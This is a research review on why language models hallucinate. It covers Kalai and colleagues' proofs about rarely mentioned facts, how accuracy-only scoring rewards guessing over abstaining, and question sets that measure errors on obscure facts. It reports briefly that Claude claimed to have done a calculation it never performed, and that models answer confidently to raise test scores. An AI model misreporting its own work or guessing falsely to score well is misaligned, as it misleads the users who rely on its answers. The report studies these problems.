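# What language models do when they lack the information to answer: the evidence on fabricated answers and the case for training models to abstain

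## What it means for a model to lack information, and how its answers are counted

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to continue a text with words that are likely to follow. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are chat services that run on such models. Many of their answers to factual questions are right, but when they lack the information for an answer, they often give one that is specific, fluent and false. Researchers call this hallucination.

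A small case comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article written mostly by OpenAI staff. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not even match. DeepSeek's version was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three expansions are wrong, though the letters do have real meanings. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for film and television workers, uses them, and NIH's *PGGB on Biowulf* describes a genomics program called the Pangenome Graph Builder. A careful person who had met neither would admit it, or ask where the letters came from. ChatGPT came closest, since it began by noting that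 the letters can mean different things in different contexts. Then it supplied a wrong meaning anyway. (The article's note on web search seems to contain a misprint; the likely sense is that none of the three looked the letters up.)

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the same calculation on the longer text. In the example that *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives, "Once upon a time" probably leads to "there", the text becomes "Once upon a time there", and the loop goes round again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with each word conditional on the words before it:

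p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers until these probabilities fit the training text. A chat service's software presents the user's question as one side of a dialogue, and the model continues with the other side.

No term in that product represents truth. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the examples of "Neil Armstrong" as a likely continuation of a sentence about the first person to walk on the Moon, and "the Shire" as a likely continuation of a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned. The model performs the same kind of calculation for both, although Armstrong was a real man and Frodo is a character in a novel. It also does so when the training text held nothing useful. The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to one, so there is always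 something to pick, and after "PGGB stands for" the likely picks are words that look like the start of an expansion. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that training always requires a guess at the next word. "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, but it has to be more probable than everything that resembles an answer. Developers raise its probability in later training.

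Shanahan also makes a stronger but less certain claim, that nothing that happens inside a bare model can be sensitive to the truth of the sequences it predicts. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites several experiments in which researchers used a model's internal activity to assess whether its output was accurate. A model can generate an answer without having the fact, but whether having or lacking the fact leaves some trace inside the model is a separate, empirical question.

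### Where the information can be missing

A knowledge gap occurs when the information needed for a correct answer is missing from the model, the material the user supplied, or the world.

A model can lack information because its training text never included it. Kalai and colleagues use their lead author's birthday as an example. If no training text mentions it, a pretrained model that has to complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will still produce a date. A great many facts are missing from the training text or appear only once, in an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting, and Kalai and colleagues prove that facts that appear only once lead to errors. More training text or a web search can supply the missing information.

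*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* defines whether a model possesses a fact by considering every question-and-answer pair (q, a) that expresses it. The model possesses the fact if it assigns the right answer a probability P(a | q) above some threshold ε for at least one wording q, even if it fails to produce the answer under other wordings. It lacks the fact if the probability stays below ε for every wording. This is hard to establish because nobody can try every wording, and a wrong answer to one question does not prove that the model lacks the fact. In the PGGB case, the three models may never have learned the Production Guild's initials in training, or they may have learned them and failed to produce them for that question.

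A gap in the supplied material is easier to establish because the experimenter controls the material. For example, a user might supply a contract and ask for its termination date when it doesn't state one, or ask what a photograph shows when the upload has failed. An answer based on the model's general knowledge of contracts may be true, but it would still lack support because the question was about this document. The remedy is to supply the missing page or file.

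In the remaining case, no answer is available. The survey defines this case as knowledge that no human has, so the set of valid question-and-answer pairs is empty. It includes questions about undecided future events and questions that rest on a false premise. An unlisted birthday is a borderline case, because Kalai and colleagues count it among the questions that will stay unanswerable, although the person concerned could answer it. For a system that has only text to go on, an answer missing from the text is no different from one that nobody knows.

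The right response depends on where the information is missing. If the model never learned a fact, saying "I don't know" is a temporary solution until someone adds a search tool. If an attachment is missing, the model should ask for it. If no answer exists, the model should decline or point out what is wrong with the question, because this is the only case where better data and tools can never help.

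### What counts as hallucination

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods stated confidently. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also includes fluent statements that lack support or depart from the supplied context. The contract example requires this broader definition, because a statement can be true and still have no basis in the document. This report therefore uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported.

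Hallucinations and knowledge gaps can occur together, but each can also occur alone. Kalai and colleagues discuss the mistaken claim that "SPELL" contains three Ls. A model that makes this error has the word in front of it, but it represents text as tokens, which are poorly suited to counting letters. A model that does lack information may decline to answer, or it may guess correctly, as a random guess at a birthday will about once in 365 attempts. A grader who sees only the answer will count the correct guess as knowledge.

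Lying is different, because a liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to accept it. Shanahan argues that a simple question-answering system has no communicative intent and, properly speaking, no beliefs, and without those it cannot lie. He does not rule out that some system based on a language model could have them. When Claude claimed to have done a calculation and researchers found no evidence of it inside the model, Anthropic, Claude's developer, compared this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is giving an answer without caring whether it is true. That comparison still attributes a human attitude to the model, whereas "hallucination" describes the statement and implies no intent to deceive.

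A model can also repeat a falsehood it learned in training, such as a popular misconception that appears on thousands of web pages. A grader will mark the answer wrong like any other false answer, but the error comes from accurately reproducing mistaken text, not from lacking information. Kalai and colleagues accept that false training text is one cause of hallucination, but they assume error-free text in their proof and still derive errors. Cleaning up the training data should therefore help with misconceptions but do little for errors about birthdays.

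### Declining to answer

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a matter of degree. A model that declines and then suggests a possible answer has partially abstained. The survey classes ignoring the question or answering a different one as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

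Their framework scores each exchange on three functions with values from 0 to 1. The function a(x) measures how answerable the question x is, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its response y, and h measures how well the question and response accord with human values, such as safety and privacy. The system should abstain fully if any of the three is 0 and answer if all are 1. For values in between, the designer chooses a rule that combines them.

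Because of the function h, this definition covers more than knowledge gaps. A chatbot that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions abstains in the survey's sense, even if its training text contained the instructions. From here on, "abstention" means only declining to answer because knowledge is missing, which depends on a and c alone. The wording of a reply may not show which kind of abstention it is. Wen and colleagues list five ways in which models express abstention, and one of them, a bare statement that the model cannot assist, gives no reason.

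A model can also make a mistake by declining a question it could have answered correctly. This is a false abstention, which some researchers call over-refusal.

A system that declines to answer when its confidence is low needs a reliable measure of confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated or computed, matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30%, it rains about 30% of the time. Similarly, a well-calibrated model is right on about 30% of the answers to which it gives 30% confidence, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

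A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues show this with two extreme cases in which a model reports 0% confidence in every answer. If all its answers are wrong, the model is perfectly calibrated but always hallucinates. If they are all right, it never hallucinates, but its calibration is as bad as possible. If a model is well calibrated, a developer can use its confidence figures, but someone still has to decide how low the confidence must fall before the model declines to answer.

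### Counting the answers

When a model may decline to answer, each question has at least three possible outcomes, and researchers can combine them into a score in several ways. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a question set from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, sorts replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Accuracy is c / (c + p + i + a). Its "hallucination rate" is i / (p + i + a), the wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model did not answer correctly. Its main score is 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which on a test of 100 questions is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

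Suppose two models take such a test and no answer is partially correct. Model A gets 57 right, gets 37 wrong, and declines 6. Model B gets 46 right, gets 19 wrong, and declines 35.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 57/100 = 57% | 46/100 = 46% | A |
| Wrong ÷ answers given | 37/94 = 39% | 19/65 = 29% | B |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 37/43 = 86% | 19/54 = 35% | B |
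| Right minus wrong | 57 − 37 = 20 | 46 − 19 = 27 | B |

Model A has higher accuracy than B but does worse on every other measure. It answers 29 more questions, which yields 11 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer cancels a fraction L of a right one, A scores 57 − 37L and B scores 46 − 19L, so A scores higher when L is below 11/18, or about 0.61, and B scores higher above that. A is the better model for a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, but B is better for questions about drug doses, where an error can do serious harm.

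The two error shares in the table are easy to confuse. When model A gives an answer, there is a 39% chance that it is wrong. The 86% is how often A gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets a high value on this measure as a sign of overconfidence, not ignorance. The value can be alarmingly high even for a model that is rarely wrong. A model that gets 95 questions right, gets 5 wrong and never declines has a hallucination rate of 100% by this formula. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a published "hallucination rate".

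The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made more than three times as many errors. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, three different models lead on accuracy, hallucination rate, and right answers minus wrong answers.

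The right-minus-wrong score also has a flaw, because a model can rank well by declining every question. It would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. All of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions, but the score still has to be read alongside accuracy to distinguish a cautious model from a useless one.

The instructions in the prompt also affect how often a model declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident. When Kalai and colleagues added a note to GPT-5-mini's prompt that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

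## Theory: why rare facts and right-or-wrong scoring lead to guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing with two arguments, one about pretraining and one about later training. They first prove that a model that fits its pretraining text well will make false statements about facts the text rarely mentions, even if every sentence in the text is true. They then argue that later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but developers compare models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention, so guessing raises a model's expected score.

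The proof grew out of earlier work by two of the article's four authors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) imagine a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts such sentences well is useful in a phone keyboard, where it can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes such a sentence itself, the sentence will almost certainly be false, because hardly any combination of person, food, place and day matches a real lunch. Pretraining optimises models for prediction, and chat services then use the trained models to write.

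The 2023 proof covered only text that a model produces without a question, and it left out "I don't know" as a possible reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint of the *Nature* article, added both. (The theorem numbers below follow *Nature*. In the preprint, Theorem 1 is Corollary 1 and Theorem 3 is Theorem 2.)

### Turning a writer into a classifier

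The proof compares writing with the easier task of deciding whether a finished text is valid. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and defines a test in which every item must be labeled as valid or as an error. Half of the items come from the training text, which the proof assumes has no errors, and the other half are picked uniformly at random from E.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability q(x) to every text x. The rule is to label x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of items that this rule labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Theorem 1 states that

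err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Let T be the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off 1/|E|. Training text falls in T with probability p(T), and the model's output falls in T with probability q(T). The term δ is the absolute difference between these two probabilities, |q(T) − p(T)|.

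The proof considers the two ways in which the rule can mislabel an item:

- It can accept an error that the model rates above the cut-off. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It can reject a valid text that the model rates at or below the cut-off. Twice the weight of these items in the test equals the probability that training text falls below the cut-off. The model's own writing falls there about as often, within δ. The valid texts in that region can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be errors.

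Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

A birthday example shows how close the theorem's lower bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and must name one of 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. If it spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and mislabels the whole valid half of the test. So err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is 0, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

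Now suppose that "I don't know" is a valid reply, and that the training distribution gives the date half the time and "I don't know" the other half. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has to depart from its training text to do so, abstaining twice as often as the text does. This difference makes δ equal to 1/2 and pushes the bound below zero, so the model's lack of errors is consistent with the theorem.

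Pretraining tends to reduce that departure. It minimises the average of −log q(x) over the training texts. Suppose the model's probabilities for the texts in T are multiplied by a factor s and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. As s moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate of q(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. Whenever δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind would therefore lower the loss, and training will tend to produce it if the model is flexible enough. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a small δ after pretraining. As indirect support, the preprint reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

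For the same reason, adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. The model learns to write "I don't know" about as often as it appears in that text, and it still has to give some answer in its other replies.

In the theorem, a model is calibrated if its writing falls in T as often as its training text does, and δ measures how far a model departs from this. A developer deciding whether a model should answer needs a different kind of calibration, a match between the model's confidence and its correctness. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is low may have a large δ and still report its confidence accurately.

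### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 reduces a question about writing to one about classification, but it doesn't identify which texts are hard to classify. Spelling is easy to classify because a few regular patterns separate right from wrong. Kalai and Vempala contrast systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, with arbitrary facts, which no rule can supply. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the 1977 publication of *The Shining* as an example. Nothing else about the novel implies that year, so a model can learn it only from text that states it.

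The amount of error then depends on how many arbitrary facts the training text left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the sample alone, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training set has ten statements about birthdays, of which four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and three give the birthdays of three other people, once each. If one statement is removed at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere else in the set is 3 in 10, because three of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once. Turing's estimate uses the same figure for the next statement drawn from outside the set, so there is about a 30% chance that it will be about someone new. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

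Kalai and colleagues adapt the estimate to questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by N, the number of training examples. They assume that each question's correct answer was drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the other questions.

Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement. If the training data never answers a question, the model's output cannot depend on the correct answer, so the proof can treat that answer as drawn after training has finished. On such questions the "is it valid" test is a coin toss, with an average error of 1/2. Twice err_iiv is therefore at least about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Putting this into a version of Theorem 1 for questions gives Theorem 3, which holds with a probability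 of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the question with the fewest. The 2 is the number of valid replies to each question, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for luck in which examples ended up in the training data.

For birthdays, |E_c| is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the bound depends on N as follows:

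| Training examples about birthdays (N) | Allowance for luck | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

In the article's simplified version of the result, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of all birthday facts. This is a good approximation only when the number of training examples, N, is very large. With 100,000 examples, the theorem does not guarantee any hallucination rate above zero.

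The theorem's second half shows that a much stronger bound is impossible. One calibrated method memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, which is 20.1% for 100 million birthday examples. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%.

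These percentages are shares of all replies when people ask each question as often as it occurs in the training data, so Einstein's birthday comes up repeatedly. A test about people known only from an obituary would produce a far higher error rate, and researchers have built such tests. Almost every country's capital, by contrast, appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero. The bound then doesn't imply that the model must make errors, which is consistent with models rarely getting capitals wrong.

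### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong marking

The proof applies to a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce hallucination, and Theorem 3 does not rule out teaching it to abstain on obscure birthdays. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it still gave a different wrong date each time.

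One explanation for guessing is how developers score models. Suppose a model has a probability P of being right if it answers. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, answering earns P points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever P is above zero. On 365 questions about birthdays it doesn't know, a model that guesses will get about one right and 364 wrong, and will finish about one point ahead of a model that abstains.

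A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns P − (1 − P)L on average, which is greater than zero only if

P > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, t is 0 and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 point raises t to 50%, 3 points to 75%, and 9 points to 90%. For the unknown birthdays, where P is 1/365, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. A test can also score wrong answers as 0 and give t points for an abstention, which creates the same incentive.

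The preprint lists several examination systems that penalize wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. To see how common such penalties are in tests of language models, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025 and the ten tests behind them. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which requires repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, where another model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

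The survey covers only ten tests, and its leaderboards were chosen for their influence, not to represent the whole field. One of them, HELM, draws on a much larger library that includes tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. The survey is also more than a year old. Since then, Artificial Analysis has published a ranking based on right answers minus wrong ones, and Anthropic has reported a similar "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6. Under both scores, a model gains on average by answering whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is too low for a question about the load limit of an elevator.

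Kalai and colleagues want to change the main tests, because adding a separate hallucination test would do little if all the main scores still reward guessing. They also want each prompt to state the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They propose checking this by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several stated confidence thresholds.

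### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026 to see how scoring affects the case for a safer method, a consistency check. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it replied "I don't know". The table shows the average score per question without the check and then with it. The last two columns subtract one point for each wrong answer.

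| Model | Accuracy, prompt states no scoring rule | Right minus wrong, prompt states no scoring rule | Right minus wrong, prompt states the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy. Based on the first two columns, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42% of all questions, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors. With a penalty stated in the prompt, the check raised all four scores.

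The middle column complicates the case for open rubrics, because the check also raised every score when the prompt didn't mention a penalty. For three of the four models, it raised scores more than when the prompt stated the penalty. The penalty itself turns the check from a disadvantage into an advantage, whether or not the model is told about it. Stating the rule helps in a different way, because models adjust to it. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

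Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the prompt states that errors carry no penalty, with gains of 0.01 to 0.02. That result comes from a different procedure. The prompt tells the model always to guess, so instead of abstaining, the system has the model choose the better of its two answers. The gain therefore doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

The models' adjustments were also too small. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Clear incentives in a prompt are not enough to stop a model from answering too often if it overestimates its chance of being right. Later experiments address whether applying the penalty during training works better.

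The incentive account has a more basic gap. The calculation shows that guessing raises accuracy, and the survey shows that accuracy dominates the leaderboards, but neither measures how much of the guessing in current models results from developers pursuing those scores. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions gave it a lower accuracy score than the older o4-mini, which does not fit the account easily. When the prompt asked both models for their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, which supports the narrower claim that ordinary scoring can hide what a cautious model is able to answer.

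Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. They acknowledge, too, that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess", which may often be the most useful replies.

### How much of the problem the proof explains

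The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues argue that relaxing these assumptions should lead to more errors, so the bound would still hold. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious about their own version, in which each document contains at most one fact. They acknowledge that the minimum rate of hallucination might be lower for real documents, which each contain many related facts.

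The 2023 framework also defines a fact in an unusual way. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution that produced the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The later theorems avoid this by letting the analyst choose which texts count as errors.

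The theory has more trouble explaining invented references. Authors, publishers and libraries all advertise published work, so most titles should appear many times in a large training set. Kalai and Vempala concluded that pretraining gives models no statistical reason to hallucinate references. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. In an example from the preprint, three chatbots were asked in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. They gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and two of the chatbots named the wrong university. The real dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, dates from 2001.

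This does not contradict the theorem, since a lower bound of zero is compatible with any number of errors, but it does mean that something else causes them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is a poor fit for the task, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their clearest example of a poor fit is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model cannot distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Poor fit is a plausible explanation for the reference errors that the singleton bound leaves out, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

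A model can also give a false answer when it has the relevant fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which a short biography fits two similar scientists until a final detail rules one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had only the candidates' names to choose from. Models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The researchers attribute the errors to strong associations from pretraining that outweigh the decisive detail. Neither rarity nor a missing fact explains such errors, and a penalty for wrong answers would prevent them only if the model were less confident in those cases.

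Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton relation most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They started with bigram models, which choose each word based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

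Errors rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but that rate alone would have predicted the number of errors poorly. At the highest singleton rates, the models made about half as many errors as a perfectly calibrated model would have to make. The theory attributes the difference to miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an equation with fixed coefficients, but found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. They therefore treat the relation as qualitative.

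They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. They also tested the theory's suggestion that deliberate miscalibration can reduce errors. For T5-small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples at the end increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

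The reduction came from making the models more likely to produce biographies they had already learned, and they did not learn to say "I don't know". That helps when a model writes freely, but a user who asks about someone outside the training data still needs the model to abstain. The evidence is also limited because all four models are tiny by current standards and learned the facts in fine-tuning, whereas the theorem is about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely confirming their relation. The study lists two reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

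This report has no comparable test of a commercial model. Such a test would require counting how often each fact appears in the training data. It would also require measuring the model's calibration over facts, which Kalai and Vempala describe as computationally intractable for many models. Theorem 3 explains why models make errors on facts that appear only once in the training data, but without these measurements it cannot predict a particular chatbot's error rate.

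### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, and later training can trade calibration for fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala therefore explicitly reject the reading that the problem has no solution. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do make that stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They argue that no language model can learn every computable function, meaning every rule a computer program could carry out, so a model used as a general problem solver will be wrong on some inputs, whatever its design or training.

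*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes an argument of this kind. It lists all possible models of a certain class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than the output of h₀, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than the output of h₁, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. The argument is very general because it needs no assumption about rare facts or training data. However, it reveals little about ordinary questions, because it defines the correct answers solely to contradict the models.

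In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had no training after pretraining. They describe a system that never hallucinates, built from a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

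The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a failure. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and the correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination when the correct answer is a number. Under the definition in this report, an abstention is not a hallucination, because it makes no false or unsupported claim about the subject of the question. No model can answer everything correctly, but a model can abstain instead of inventing an answer.

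Kalai and colleagues' example proves only that a system without hallucinations is possible. A database that declines almost every question is a poor substitute for a chatbot, and avoiding false answers is harder when the system must still answer most of what people ask. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and Kalavasis and colleagues, all cited in the preprint, identified a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

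Inevitable errors may also be rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of Xu and colleagues' theorem, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model fail on infinitely many inputs. That result is compatible with a very low rate of hallucination, because those inputs may seldom come up. For example, there are infinitely many possible inputs longer than a million words, and a model could fail on all of them without a typical user ever noticing.

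## Question sets on real facts: errors on rare facts and how seldom models decline

The singleton bound predicts errors on facts that appear only once in the training data. Researchers look for this pattern in real models by asking them questions with known answers and estimating how rare each fact is. The first such studies recorded only accuracy, so they show that models fail on rare facts but not whether the models invent an answer or admit ignorance. With later question sets, researchers count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

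### Counting documents in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured rarity most directly, by counting the training documents relevant to each question. For a question asking in what city the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They took the questions from two existing sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and used models whose training text is public, mainly the BLOOM and GPT-Neo families.

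Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues' count of relevant documents is rough. In a sample of 300 that they read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and the rest contained none. They also dropped questions with no relevant documents, attributing the lack of documents to software errors. Their rarest group covers questions with 1 to 10 relevant documents, so the study doesn't isolate facts that appear exactly once.

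Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder regardless of what the training text contains. Human annotators who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

To test the cause more directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each rarity group, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had originally had only a few, both models did poorly and the deletion made little difference. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may explain a small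 part of the drop.

These results don't show how the models failed. The prompt contained four sample questions, each followed by an answer, and a reply earned credit only if it exactly matched an accepted answer, so "I don't know" would have counted as an error, just as a made-up city would.

### Popularity as a substitute for the count

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so other researchers estimate a fact's rarity from the popularity of its subject. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Mallen and colleagues measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

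The strongest of the ten models Mallen and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3, got 35% of all the questions right but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Even 19% overstates what the model had learned about obscure subjects, because some answers are easy to guess. A person's name often hints at their nationality, and "red" is a good guess for a color. On questions about countries, accuracy was high and didn't depend on popularity, which Mallen and colleagues took as a sign of guessing.

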